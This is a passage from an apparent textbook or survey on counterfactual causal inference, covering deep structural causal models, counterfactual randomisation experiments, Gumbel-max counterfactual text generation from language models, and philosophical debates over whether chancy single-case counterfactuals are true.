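Deep structural causal models use neural networks as their functions. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested some on ellipses. The noise is the ellipse's two axes, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the point at that angle. Given one point, the network has to predict the rest of the ellipse. With a measured common cause, Z, their method had an average error of 1%, while two networks that did not use the causal structure had errors above 6,500%. When the researchers shuffled the angles to remove confounding and trained a network without Z, the error was still 607%, because randomisation does not rule out the rotations.

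De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used optimal transport to reduce the error on randomised angles to 0.8%. The test suits their assumption, because changing the angle only stretches or shrinks each coordinate. A similar network with neither optimal transport nor a guarantee had an error of only 2.3%. A third version had an error of 47% because its training procedure accidentally made the noise depend on the angle.

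That third version did fairly well on two common consistency checks. One tests whether a model returns the original outcome when nothing changes, and the other tests whether changing the cause and then changing it back restores the outcome. Researchers often rely on checks like these for real images, where the true counterfactuals are unknown. The same team altered chest X-rays to show what they would have looked like if the patient had been of a different race. A classifier recognised the new race almost as well as it recognised race in real images. The team warns that such results do not show that the counterfactuals are identified.

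Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a more direct check. They train one network on the data, then train a second to fit equally well while making its counterfactuals as different as possible from the first network's. They train the second network to minimise its ordinary training loss plus (difference − target)², where "difference" measures how far apart the two networks' counterfactuals are, and gradually raise the target.

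The first test used a simulated image property, brightness, which depends on line thickness and one-dimensional noise through a monotone function. Forcing two networks to disagree immediately worsened their fit to the data. In a second test, with two-dimensional noise and outcomes, the networks still fit well until their normalised disagreement reached about 1, which is roughly the error from predicting that the intervention would change nothing.

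A large disagreement is a clear warning, but a small one is harder to interpret because the search may have missed a model that disagrees more, and it covers only functions that the chosen networks can represent. In the brightness test, the researchers had built the monotone form into both networks, so the agreement depended on that assumption.

### When units plausibly keep their ranks

Rank preservation is most plausible when only one hidden quantity matters and it clearly works in the same direction under every treatment. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give the example of video streaming, where the noise is the capacity of the network link, the treatment is the video's bitrate, and the outcome is the download speed. A faster link gives a faster download at any bitrate. They used a simulator's true counterfactuals to test their method against a standard one that assumes bitrate does not affect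 download speed. Their mean squared error was about 4% of the standard method's when the bitrates were random, and about 10% with either an instrument or a measured common cause.

Patients are less likely to fit this description. Ana's score without the drug might depend mostly on her immune system, and her score with it on how quickly her liver breaks the drug down. A patient with a strong immune system and a fast liver could then rank high without the drug and low with it. Both traits are part of the noise, but no single number ranks patients in the same order under both treatments. Even if we measured a patient's outcome under one treatment perfectly, we would then still have a distribution of possible outcomes under the other, as in the random-curve model of the dose example.

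Some monotone model always fits the data, so a good fit doesn't show whether the real system is monotone. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let F_x be the distribution function of the outcome under treatment x. Then the model f(x, u) = F_x⁻¹(u) exactly reproduces the outcome distributions in both groups of a randomised trial, even if the drug reverses every patient's rank.

Data on other characteristics can sometimes refute rank preservation. Suppose women make up 70% of the top tenth of untreated patients but only 30% of the top tenth of treated patients. Randomisation gives both groups the same mix of patients, apart from sampling error, and the drug does not change anyone's sex, so some patients must have changed rank. The analyst could then assume that patients keep their ranks only within their own sex, which would give different counterfactuals. Finding no such difference for sex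 or age would not confirm rank preservation, because patients of the same sex and age could still have swapped places.

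## Experiments that measure some counterfactual quantities directly

Experimenters can sample some counterfactuals directly, without having to fill in unobserved outcomes by assuming, for instance, that patients keep their ranks. One example is how often people who decide against a drug would have recovered with it. This quantity combines a choice made in one world with an outcome from another, but measuring it doesn't require anyone to be both treated and untreated.

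### Recording a choice before overriding it

In an ordinary randomised trial, random assignment replaces the patient's choice, so nobody learns what she would have chosen. In 2015, Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl described a way to keep this information by recording what each person would choose before randomising what they get.

In the earlier example, half the patients choose the drug, and 90% of the takers and 40% of the decliners recover. A doctor could ask every patient for their choice but then assign the treatment by coin flip. About half the decliners would get the drug, and 50% of those would recover, which is the figure we calculated earlier by subtraction. With two treatments, the experiment only confirms the calculation. But in the example with three doses, the experiment would measure how often patients who choose no drug would recover on the high dose, a rate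 that subtraction could only place between 20% and 100%.

The method works only if the recorded choice is the one the person would have made. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, mention people who introspect about what they are inclined to do, or who reveal it by a gesture before they decide. A patient who knows that a coin flip will decide her treatment whatever she says might answer carelessly. The doctor would then be measuring recovery among patients who say they would decline treatment, and these may not be the patients who would actually have gone without it.

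### Changing what one mechanism receives

Raghavan and Bareinboim extend the idea from people's choices to any variable whose value an experimenter can change for some of its effects but not others. They call this counterfactual randomisation.

Their main example is a system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect it penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect how fast people drive, for example because other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors want to know how often the system would ticket drivers if their cars looked red but they drove as they would in a blue car. This is the kind of nested counterfactual that defines a natural direct effect. Ordinary experiments don't determine it here, because hidden factors such as obstacles on the road can affect both the driving and the footage.

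The auditors can measure it by editing the footage:

1. They take clips of blue cars, recolour the cars red, and record how often the system issues a ticket.
2. The drivers were in blue cars, so their speeds are the ones they would drive at in blue cars.
3. The system gets information about colour only from the pixels, so its decision is the one it would have made for a red car at that speed.
4. If nothing else connects a driver's choice of colour with speeding or tickets, drivers of blue cars can represent all drivers. Otherwise, the auditors can first assign cars to drivers at random.

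If the system tickets 12% of the original blue cars and 15% of the recoloured ones, the direct effect of colour is 3 percentage points.

The auditors don't need to assume the independence between worlds that Robins and Richardson objected to, because each clip combines the two settings in one real event. Their experiment resembles the nicotine-free cigarette example, since the pixels are a component of colour that affects only the ticketing system. They must still assume that the editing changes nothing else that affects the system.

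The same method works when one variable affects two decisions. Suppose a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid, and both models can infer race only from the applicant's name. The college can put a different name on each model's copy of the application. It can first measure how often applicants pass the admissions screen but are refused aid when both copies have a name associated with one race. It can then compare that rate with the rate when only the aid copy's name is changed to one associated with another race.

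In 1,000 simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained the models to keep this difference small, and nearly all met the target of 5 percentage points. Nearly half missed it when trained with fairness measures based on ordinary experiments instead. A difference of zero still doesn't guarantee that race affects no one, because the aid model could reject some applicants for having one name and an equal number for having the other.

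### Which combinations an experimenter can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a unit can go through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, the ticketing system processes each clip once, and a patient's body responds once in a particular illness, either to treatment or to no treatment. They give an algorithm for deciding which combinations of quantities an experimenter can measure on the same unit under this constraint.

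The algorithm needs a causal graph, a list of the experimenter's possible actions and the combination of interest. It goes through the variables from causes to effects and does the following for each:

1. For every quantity in the combination, it works out which value of the variable each later mechanism must receive. This may be a value set by the experimenter or the natural value.
2. It reports failure if a mechanism would have to receive two different values, or if the experimenter has no way to supply the required one. It also fails if the combination includes the variable's natural value but the experimenter would have to overwrite it.
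3. Otherwise, the experimenter randomises the inputs that need setting, discards the unit if the random values are not the required ones, and records the variable.

Consider the combination X = 0 and Y_1 = 1, meaning that the patient would choose no drug but would recover with it. The algorithm checks treatment first. X = 0 requires her natural choice, and Y_1 = 1 requires the mechanism for recovery to receive the drug. A doctor who can record her choice before overriding it can meet both requirements. The algorithm then checks recovery, which appears in only one version, Y_1, so the doctor can observe it. The combination can therefore be sampled, even if hidden factors affect both choice and recovery.

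To answer Ana's question, we would also need the condition that she did not recover without the drug, or Y = 0. The algorithm fails when we add this condition, because the mechanism for recovery would have to receive both her natural choice of no drug and the drug itself. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that whenever the algorithm fails, no other sequence of the listed actions can produce the sample.

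Whether an experiment can measure a counterfactual quantity directly can depend on a variable that isn't part of that quantity's definition. Suppose we want to measure a patient's recovery with a drug together with her sleep without it. This is possible if the drug affects recovery and sleep through separate mechanisms and the experimenter can control whether each mechanism receives the drug. If the drug affects both through the same enzyme, that enzyme would have to respond to the drug and to its absence at once. An experimenter with every possible power of this kind can sample the quantities together exactly when no variable is needed in two different versions, counting the quantities themselves and everything upstream of them except the treatments the experimenter sets.

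### Making better decisions

A person's inclination can be useful information even if acting on it would be a mistake. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a "Greedy Casino", where a gambler considers the policy of playing the machine she wasn't inclined to play. Suppose each machine pays out 15% of the time to gamblers who were drawn to it and 45% of the time to the others. In a trial that assigns machines at random, both would pay out 30% of the time, but gamblers who go against their inclination would win 45% of the time.

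Raghavan and Bareinboim take this further with an invented social media user who wants to stay within a daily time limit. Each evening she chooses between desktop and mobile, while the platform may be exploiting preferences she can't observe. They compare four strategies:

| Strategy | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Ignore her inclination and use the device that does best in a randomised trial | 70% |
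| Note her inclination and use the device that works best given that inclination | 75% |
| Also log in on a random device to see which adverts appear, then choose a device for the evening | 80% |

Her inclination and the adverts both carry information about the hidden preferences. The last strategy needs two interventions on the same variable, because the device that determines the adverts can differ from the one she uses for the rest of the evening. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, for a general class of problems like this one, no strategy based on quantities that can be sampled does better. The size of the advantage depends on the environment. Noting her inclination and the adverts would not help if they were unrelated to how she responds to each device.

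These interventions also create many more options. If a two-valued variable has three effects, an ordinary experimenter can set it to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. An experimenter who can control the input to each effect separately has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 options. Park and Lee extend their work on causal decision-making to this case. They use the causal graph to remove options that are equivalent to others or can't be the best, while always keeping at least one optimal option. Their method requires the analyst to state which interventions are physically possible, since a counterfactual can be well defined even if no one can carry out the corresponding experiment.

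### What remains out of reach

Experiments that measure some counterfactuals directly may also let an analyst calculate others. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) give a complete algorithm for such calculations and prove a limit on what they can achieve. Some quantities can't be sampled even by an experimenter who can separately control what every mechanism receives from each of its causes. These quantities can't be calculated from that experimenter's data and the causal graph without a further assumption, such as monotonicity.

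This limit is stricter than those lower in the hierarchy. A causal graph sometimes lets an analyst calculate the result of an experiment from observational data alone, or the result of a counterfactual experiment from ordinary experiments. But no graph lets an analyst use the results of the ideal experiments to calculate a quantity that those experiments cannot measure directly.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the share of patients who would recover with the drug but not without it, can't be measured directly because the same mechanism would have to act on the same patient with two different inputs. Recording people's choices doesn't help. In the example where half the patients choose the drug, it only confirms the recovery rates for takers and decliners that were already found by subtraction, so the share of patients helped can still be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

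Counterfactual data can still narrow the range. Suppose that in the trial with three doses, 60 of the 100 people who chose no drug did not recover, and we want to know how many of those 60 would have recovered on the high dose. Ordinary data imply only that between 20 and 100 of the whole no-drug group would recover on it, which allows any number from none of the 60 to all of them. Now suppose an experiment that records choices shows that 80 of the 100 would recover on the high dose. At most 40 of these 80 recovered without the drug, so at least 40 of the 60 who did not recover would have done so on the high dose. The range shrinks from 0–100% of the 60 to 67–100%.

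Raghavan and Bareinboim confirm this pattern in a simulation of the traffic cameras with three car colours. Counterfactual data narrowed the range for the chance that a driver's outcome would have been different in a car of another colour. The same data narrowed the range for the nested quantity behind the direct effect to a single value, the true 69%.

Their other simulation concerns counselling for people with a drug addiction. They score the benefit of counselling for each response type and compute bounds on the average. For the whole population, the average benefit is between −1.3 and 1.6, so it is unclear whether to offer counselling. But the average is between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not normally receive counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. The programme should therefore reverse its usual assignments. Since counselling is a yes-or-no treatment, the data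 for the two groups could have been calculated by subtraction from ordinary records and a trial. The advantage of recording the usual assignment is that the programme can tell which group a new participant belongs to.

### Giving one patient both treatments

A crossover trial gives each patient both treatments in turn. Whether this avoids the constraint depends on how much the noise changes between treatments.

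Suppose patients with a recurring illness take the drug in one month and not in another, in random order. Assume that the best-matched model of the 70/50 trial is correct each month, so the drug never prevents a recovery. If each patient's U_Y stays the same, 20% of patients will recover only in the month with the drug, and nobody will recover only in the month without it. If each patient gets a new U_Y every month, 35% will recover only with the drug and 15% only without it, which are the figures the independent model gives. An analyst who saw these results and assumed that U_Y stayed the same would wrongly conclude that the drug harms 15% of patients.

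Doctors can partly check whether U_Y changes between months by repeating the same treatment. If U_Y stays the same, patients who go untreated for two months will have the same outcome in both months. If it is drawn anew each month, half of them will have different outcomes. A crossover trial can therefore be good evidence about a stable condition, especially if repeated treatments always give the same result. It can't help if the first treatment cures or kills the patient.

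The first treatment may also change how the patient responds to the second. Raghavan and Bareinboim point out that even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance to the drug. They treat the patient in the second test as a new unit whose noise is unknown.

### Querying a mechanism by quantum means

The quantum method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues avoids the constraint differently, by using a superposition of 0 and 1 as the input. Each run still uses the mechanism only once and never reveals both potential responses, but the statistics over many runs depend on how the responses are paired.

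In the case of one binary cause and one binary effect, a particular joint measurement gives a positive result with probability

P(helped) + ¼ · P(always recovers) + ¼ · P(never recovers)

If a quantum device had the same response types as the 70/50 trial, this probability would be 40% in the best-matched model, 47.5% in the independent one and 55% in the opposed one.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the method determines the joint distribution of any two potential responses, however many values the cause and effect have, but not always that of three. In their example, the input and output each take the values 0, 1 and 2. One model chooses uniformly among all 27 functions from inputs to outputs. The other chooses uniformly among the nine functions U + S·x (mod 3), where x is the input and U and S are each 0, 1 or 2. For any two different inputs, every pair of outputs has probability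 1/9 in both models. But the probability that inputs 0, 1 and 2 would give outputs 0, 1 and 2 is 1/27 in the first model and 1/9 in the second. Separate quantum queries can't distinguish these models. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues leave open whether querying many copies at once could.

The advantage may not be distinctively quantum. They find that, in the binary case, it also appears in Spekkens' toy theory, which imitates some quantum effects but has a classical explanation. Either way, patients and ordinary computer programs can't accept superposed inputs.

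### Rerunning software with stored random numbers

The constraint is easier to get around with ordinary programs, because we can often rerun them from exactly the same state. If the ticketing system is deterministic, the auditors can run it on both the original and the recoloured version of every clip and count the clips that get a ticket in both colours, in neither, only in red and only in blue. This gives the shares of all four response types, which no experiment on patients can provide. If the program uses random numbers, the auditors can save them from the first run and reuse them in the second.

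A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A sampler then uses random numbers to pick one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If we store the random numbers, we can reuse them with a different prompt to see what the output would have been. But the answer depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

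Suppose a model continues the prompts "A spring coat should be" and "A winter coat should be" with these probabilities:

| Next word | Spring prompt | Winter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| red | 30% | 10% |
| green | 40% | 40% |
| blue | 30% | 50% |

One sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals in the order red, green, blue, and draws the number 0.6. With the spring prompt, green covers 0.3 to 0.7, so the output is "green". With the winter prompt and the same number, green covers 0.1 to 0.5, so the output is "blue".

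Another sampler uses the Gumbel-max rule and draws noise of 0.1 for red, 0.9 for green and 0.5 for blue. Adding the log-probabilities for the spring prompt gives scores of −1.10, −0.02 and −0.70, so the output is again "green". For the winter prompt, the scores are −2.20, −0.02 and −0.19, so the output is still "green". The two samplers have the same token probabilities for every prompt, but one outputs "blue" for the winter coat and the other outputs "green", so any later text would build on a different word.

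These draws are not unusual. Among all the runs in which the spring prompt produces "green", the winter prompt would produce:

| Method | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order red, green, blue | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Intervals in the order green, red, blue | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel-max | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| New random numbers | 10% | 40% | 50% |

No collection of ordinary outputs could reveal which of these samplers a company uses. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that anyone who wants counterfactual text has to specify the sampler as well as the probabilities. The paper uses the Gumbel-max rule. It reports that Chatzi and colleagues, in a parallel project, compared this rule with interval sampling and found that Gumbel-max produced counterfactual texts closer to the originals.

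Ravfogel and colleagues defend their use of Gumbel noise partly with a uniqueness theorem. If a sampler gives each token a fixed score, adds independent noise from one common distribution, picks the token with the highest total, and reproduces the model's probabilities, then the noise must be Gumbel when there are more than two tokens. The theorem assumes that the sampler adds noise to scores, which interval samplers don't do. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on precedent for this assumption, since researchers have long modelled human choices this way.

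If the sampler that produced a text stored its random numbers, we can rerun it with the same numbers on a different prompt to see what that program would have produced, without having to choose a rule. Beckers questions whether this is what people want to know. If a program derives its random numbers from the time of day, the text it would have produced from a different prompt could change completely if we also suppose that the run took place a day later. Beckers prefers to treat the sampling as truly random and run the model again on the new prompt with new random numbers, as in the last row of the table. This needs no access to the sampler, so it also works with commercial models.

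When the random numbers weren't stored, as is often the case, Ravfogel and colleagues infer Gumbel noise that could have produced the text and reuse it after changing the model itself. For example, they edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. In one case, the original text had the museum established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and the counterfactual text had it established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. They also tested the edited model on 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences, most of which should have been unrelated to the Louvre. The counterfactual texts typically differed from the originals by 10–15%, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

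This is good evidence that the edit had side effects, because reusing the noise would have reproduced the original text exactly if the relevant probabilities had not changed. The 10–15% figure is harder to interpret, because another sampler with the same probabilities before and after the edit could have changed more or fewer words.

Gumbel noise also favours the token that was actually produced. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* notes that token-level counterfactuals always raise that token's probability, as in the coat example, where "green" goes from 40% to 83%. This can be misleading when the same token means something else in the new situation. If an agent answers "B" on a menu and we swap the options, the counterfactual will still favour "B", even though "B" now stands for a different action.

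*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the Gumbel-max rule to an agent that acts in an environment, so that a user can ask what the agent would have reported given different instructions. The method includes a model of the environment as well as the agent's stored random numbers, because the agent's new actions may get responses from the environment that nobody has recorded.

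The link to a stored run is weakest when a person wrote the original text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model as a stand-in for a student, infers the noise that would have led the model to produce the student's writing, and reuses that noise with a changed input. Adjusting the amount of recovered noise controls how similar the new text is to the original. But the student did not choose words by running the model's sampler, so the result is a counterfactual about the model and can't show what the student would have written.

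## Whether a single-case counterfactual is true or false when outcomes are chancy

If a program stored its random numbers, rerunning it with the same numbers and a different prompt shows what it would have written from that prompt. Nature may contain no such record. Suppose that a fair coin is indeterministic, so that nothing about the coin, the hand or the air settles in advance how a toss will land, and that nobody tosses it. The claim that it would have landed heads if tossed may be true or false without anyone knowing which, or it may be neither.

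The philosopher Robert Stalnaker separates these possibilities with two stories. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker writes that we have little inclination to think that one of them must be right in this case.

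A structural causal model treats the second story like the first. To model the coin, we write "heads if someone tosses it and U is below 0.5", where U is a number between 0 and 1. U has a value even if nobody tosses the coin, so the model determines how every untossed coin would have landed. This amounts to assuming conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the coin would have landed heads if tossed or it would not have.

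### Lewis and Stalnaker

Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) gave similar accounts of counterfactuals. On both, "if someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is true if the coin lands heads in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where someone tosses it.

Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about how to treat ties. Lewis lets many worlds tie for most similar to the actual one, and counts "it would have landed heads" as true only if the coin lands heads in all of them. An indeterministic coin lands heads in some and tails in others, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, and conditional excluded middle fails. Both "might" claims are true, because Lewis takes "it might have landed tails" to be the denial of "it would not have landed tails".

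Stalnaker assumes there is always exactly one most similar world. If the facts don't settle which one it is, there are several acceptable ways to choose, and a claim is true only if it holds under all of them. "It would have landed heads" holds under some choices but not others, so it is indeterminate. But "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" holds under every choice, so it is true.

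Lewis's view has trouble with groups. Suppose ten coins are never tossed. Lewis counts "it would have landed heads if tossed" as false for each coin, so it seems to follow that none would have landed heads. That sounds like a prediction of ten tails, which is unwarranted. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, mentions inferences of this kind as a reason to keep conditional excluded middle. A follower of Lewis can reply that we confuse two claims. Lewis accepts that each coin would have landed either heads or tails, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular side it would have landed on.

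One difficulty for Stalnaker's view is that it sounds contradictory to say that the coin might have landed tails but would have landed heads. Stalnaker explains this by reading "might" as an admission of ignorance, so the speaker asserts that the coin would have landed heads while admitting not to know it. Stefánsson objects that some uses of "might" describe physical possibilities and not just ignorance, as in this case, where the coin could have landed tails whatever anyone knew.

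A defender of conditional excluded middle can answer by comparing the untossed coin with one that is tossed. While the tossed coin is in the air, it has a 50% chance of landing tails, yet it may still be going to land heads. If a chance of tails doesn't make "it will land heads" false, perhaps it doesn't make "it would have landed heads" false either. The comparison is imperfect because only the tossed coin ever lands.

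### Hájek's scepticism

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Alan Hájek agrees with Lewis about the coin and argues that most everyday counterfactuals are false for the same reason.

A very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would have happened, as an example from Hájek shows. Suppose a coin has only a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, and consider what would have happened if it had been tossed 100 million times. If a high chance were enough, the first toss would have landed heads, and so would the second, and so on, so all of them would have. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule at least one toss would have landed tails, which is a contradiction. With a stricter standard for "high", the same contradiction arises in a longer run.

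On the usual indeterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics, almost any everyday outcome has a tiny chance of not happening. A dropped plate could fly off sideways. So "if you had dropped the plate, it would have fallen to the floor" is false, and "Ana would have recovered with the drug" is also false unless her recovery would have been certain.

Hájek's second argument doesn't depend on chance. "If you had dropped the plate" doesn't specify how, and you might have dropped it playfully and caught it with the other hand. Likewise, "if Ana had taken the drug" doesn't specify the hour or whether she took it with food. Even in a deterministic world, she might have recovered in some of these cases and not in others.

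One objection to Hájek's view is that a theory of language shouldn't make most competent speakers wrong most of the time. Hájek replies that these sentences are still reasonable to assert, and that we mistake their reasonableness for truth. Similar claims containing "probably" can also be literally true. This makes the view easier for a statistician to accept than it first seems, since "Ana would probably have recovered" may be all anyone needed. But the models in the 70/50 trial also give different values for that probability.

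### Primitive facts and free choices

Stefánsson defends the truth of ordinary counterfactuals by proposing that there are basic facts about what would have happened, called counterfacts, which don't follow from any facts about what does happen. On this view, two worlds could contain the same coins, people and laws of nature, and differ only in how one untossed coin would have landed.

Formally, a possibility is a pair of worlds, one that is actual and one that would have been actual under some supposition. Ana's response type in the trial is a similar pair.

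It is hard to see what such a fact could consist of, or how anyone could learn it. Stefánsson accepts that neither Tweedledee nor Tweedledum could have evidence about how a fair coin would have landed, but compares them to two people arguing about whether they are brains in vats. No observation could settle that argument either, yet one of them is right. The comparison shows that a fact can be unknowable, but not that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed. We already understand what it would be for someone to be a brain in a vat, whereas the two sides here dispute whether the counterfact exists at all.

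Theologians have argued about the same problem since the sixteenth century, with free choices in place of coins. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and that God used this "middle knowledge" when deciding what to create. In a standard example from the Bible, David is hiding in the town of Keilah and asks God whether Saul will come after him and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God answers yes to both, but David leaves and neither happens. Molinists therefore take God's answers to be about what would have happened if David had stayed.

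Robert Adams asked in 1977 what could make it true that Saul would have attacked. If Saul was free, his character and intentions did not guarantee an attack, so they could support only the claim that he probably would have attacked. Alvin Plantinga replied that he was more confident that some claims of this kind are true than that every truth needs something to ground it. Stefánsson's defence of counterfacts rests on a similar comparison. Every way out of Hájek's argument has some strange consequence, and accepting primitive facts about what would have happened may be less strange than accepting that nearly everything we say about it is false.

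### Using chance instead of truth

Most people would say it is 50% likely that the untossed coin would have landed heads had it been tossed. This is awkward for Lewis, whose view implies that the counterfactual is certainly false. The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested that our confidence in a counterfactual should equal the chance we think the outcome would have had, given the supposition, before events settled the matter. This rule gives the ordinary answer of 50%.

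Leitgeb (2012) defines a counterfactual as true or approximately true if the conditional chance of the outcome is very high. The claim about the plate meets this definition, but neither claim about the fair coin does.

Hájek's 100 million tosses are a problem for this proposal if "very high" means anything less than 1. But a defender can give up the principle that we can always combine separate "would" claims into one. Each of the 100 million claims is approximately true, with an error of one in a million, but the errors add up, so the combined claim is far from true. If "very high" means exactly 1, the principle holds, but the plate claim is false again.

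Other philosophers say that a counterfactual can be more or less probable, but not true or false. Stefánsson finds it hard to understand how a claim can have a probability if it can't be true. One could answer that, for an untossed coin, the 50% is the chance of heads given a toss, not the probability that the counterfactual is true.

That answer works for one supposition at a time. But the claim that a drug would help a patient is about what would happen with the drug and without it. No single conditional chance covers both suppositions, so a chance account needs another rule to determine what share of patients the drug would help.

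### Dawid's objection to potential responses

Statisticians have had the same dispute. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected to assigning each patient a pair of potential responses. Nobody can observe both responses or use data to check assumptions about how they are related, yet the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid called such pairs metaphysical, and called it fatalism to assume that a patient's responses are fixed before treatment.

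Dawid also appealed to what he named Jeffreys's law, the principle that two models should not lead to different conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. The best-matched and opposed models of the trial break this law. They predict the same results for every experiment, but the chance that Ana would have recovered with the drug is 40% in the first and 100% in the second. Dawid's alternative is to use a single outcome variable with two possible distributions, one for patients who get the drug and one for those who don't. A doctor then compares the 70% recovery rate with the drug to the 50% rate without it, and doesn't need to know how a patient's outcome with the drug relates to the same patient's outcome without it.

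Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, points out that this is essentially Lewis's objection to Stalnaker. Lin pictures nature dealing each patient two cards. The back of one reads "if you take the treatment" and the back of the other reads "if you don't". The face of each reads "cured" or "not cured". A patient turns over only the card that applies to her. To say that the other card also has a definite result on its face is to assume conditional excluded middle.

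One possible defence of the view that single-case counterfactuals are true or false is that science needs them to be. Suppose researchers offer a drug to a random half of a group. Of those offered it, 60% take the drug and 56% recover. Of the others, 10% get the drug elsewhere and 46% recover. Economists divide the difference in recovery by the difference in uptake, 0.10 / 0.50, and conclude that the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points among "compliers", the people who take it only if offered it. To prove this, they usually sort everyone into four groups: compliers, people who always take the drug, people who never do, and people who take it only if not offered it. They assume that the last group is empty. These four groups cover everyone only if there is a fact about what each person would have done in the other half of the experiment.

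This method contributed to the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics, so one could argue that we should accept whatever it requires. Lin develops that argument, then undermines it with a version of the theory that keeps the successful applications but drops conditional excluded middle. If that version works, the method's success is no evidence that there is a definite fact about what would have happened in each unobserved case.

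### Pearl's replies

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) replies that counterfactuals are no more metaphysical than physical laws. We can use Ohm's law, for example, to calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a current that nobody applied. To the charge of fatalism, he replies that the noise term includes events after the patient takes the treatment, so her response isn't fixed at birth, although all the conditions together do fix it. He assumes that large-scale events are deterministic and that only quantum phenomena might conflict with this.

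That is a good answer for Ohm's law and for many ordinary processes. It doesn't help with the untossed coin, because we stipulated that no further conditions settle the result. It also doesn't answer the point about the coupling, because no test of the drug distinguishes the best-matched model from the opposed one, whereas an engineer can test how Ohm's law relates current to voltage.

Pearl does propose a test. He reads the question of whether aspirin cured a headache as shorthand for a prediction about whether aspirin will help the same person with the next one. Researchers can follow people through several headaches and see whether those who recovered after taking aspirin benefit more than average in future. Like a crossover trial, the test works only if the relevant traits persist. For an indeterministic coin, the next toss gives no information about the one that never happened. Pearl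 and his coauthors also reject this reading in a later textbook, in their example of the driver and the freeway.

Pearl also replies that if a conclusion has no practical consequences, it doesn't matter that it rests on untestable assumptions, and if it does have consequences, we can test the assumptions by seeing how the resulting decisions turn out. But a jury's verdict that a drug killed someone has serious consequences, and later events may never show whether the jury was right.

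Perhaps the most persuasive reply is that a statistician can use response types in a calculation without believing that patients have them, provided an experiment can check the final result. Pearl compares counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians use to prove results about real ones. This reply justifies using response types to bound an average effect, but not reporting that 20% of patients are of the helped type.

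### Potential responses that are themselves chances

As a compromise between fixed responses and no responses, *The Probability of Causation Under a Stochastic Model for Individual Risk* (Robins and Greenland, 1989) gives each person one risk with the exposure and another without it, and leaves the outcome to chance. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) uses a similar setting, in which each person's outcome under each exposure has its own probability distribution.

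If outcomes are chancy, each patient in the 70/50 trial has a chance of recovering with the drug and a chance of recovering without it. The trial determines only the averages of these chances, so many populations fit it. The last column below assumes that, given a patient's two chances, her actual outcome carries no further information about the outcome she would have had if her treatment had been different.

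| Patients' chances of recovery | Patients whose chance the drug lowers | Chance that Ana would have recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: 70% with, 50% without | none | 70% |
| Half: 90% with, 70% without; half: 50% with, 30% without | none | 62% |
| Half: 90% with, 30% without; half: 50% with, 70% without | half | 78% |

Ana's failure to recover changes the answer only if patients differ. In the second population, it suggests that she belongs to the frailer half, and in the third, to the half that benefits. So stochastic responses answer Dawid's complaint about fatalism, but we still don't know how each patient's chances of recovery under different treatments are related, which is the original problem applied to chances instead of outcomes.

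### Beckers's nondeterministic models

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) changes the structural equations so that, in the simplest version, an equation can list several possible values for a variable instead of one. The coin's equation would list heads and tails if someone tosses it. To evaluate a counterfactual, we keep the actual result of every mechanism whose inputs stay the same and let the others produce any value on their lists. If the untossed coin had been tossed, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails, so neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true. This matches Lewis's verdict without needing a measure of similarity between worlds.

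When a coin was actually tossed and landed heads, Beckers counts "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" as true, because the supposition changes nothing, as in the consistency rule. In a rival theory by the logician Fausto Barbero, the sentence is not true, since the toss could have landed heads or tails. Beckers objects that this describes a different toss from the one that happened. In *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, Barbero (2023) replies that only his version preserves the predictive power of causal statements, and suspects that Beckers's counterfactuals are closer to Lewis's.

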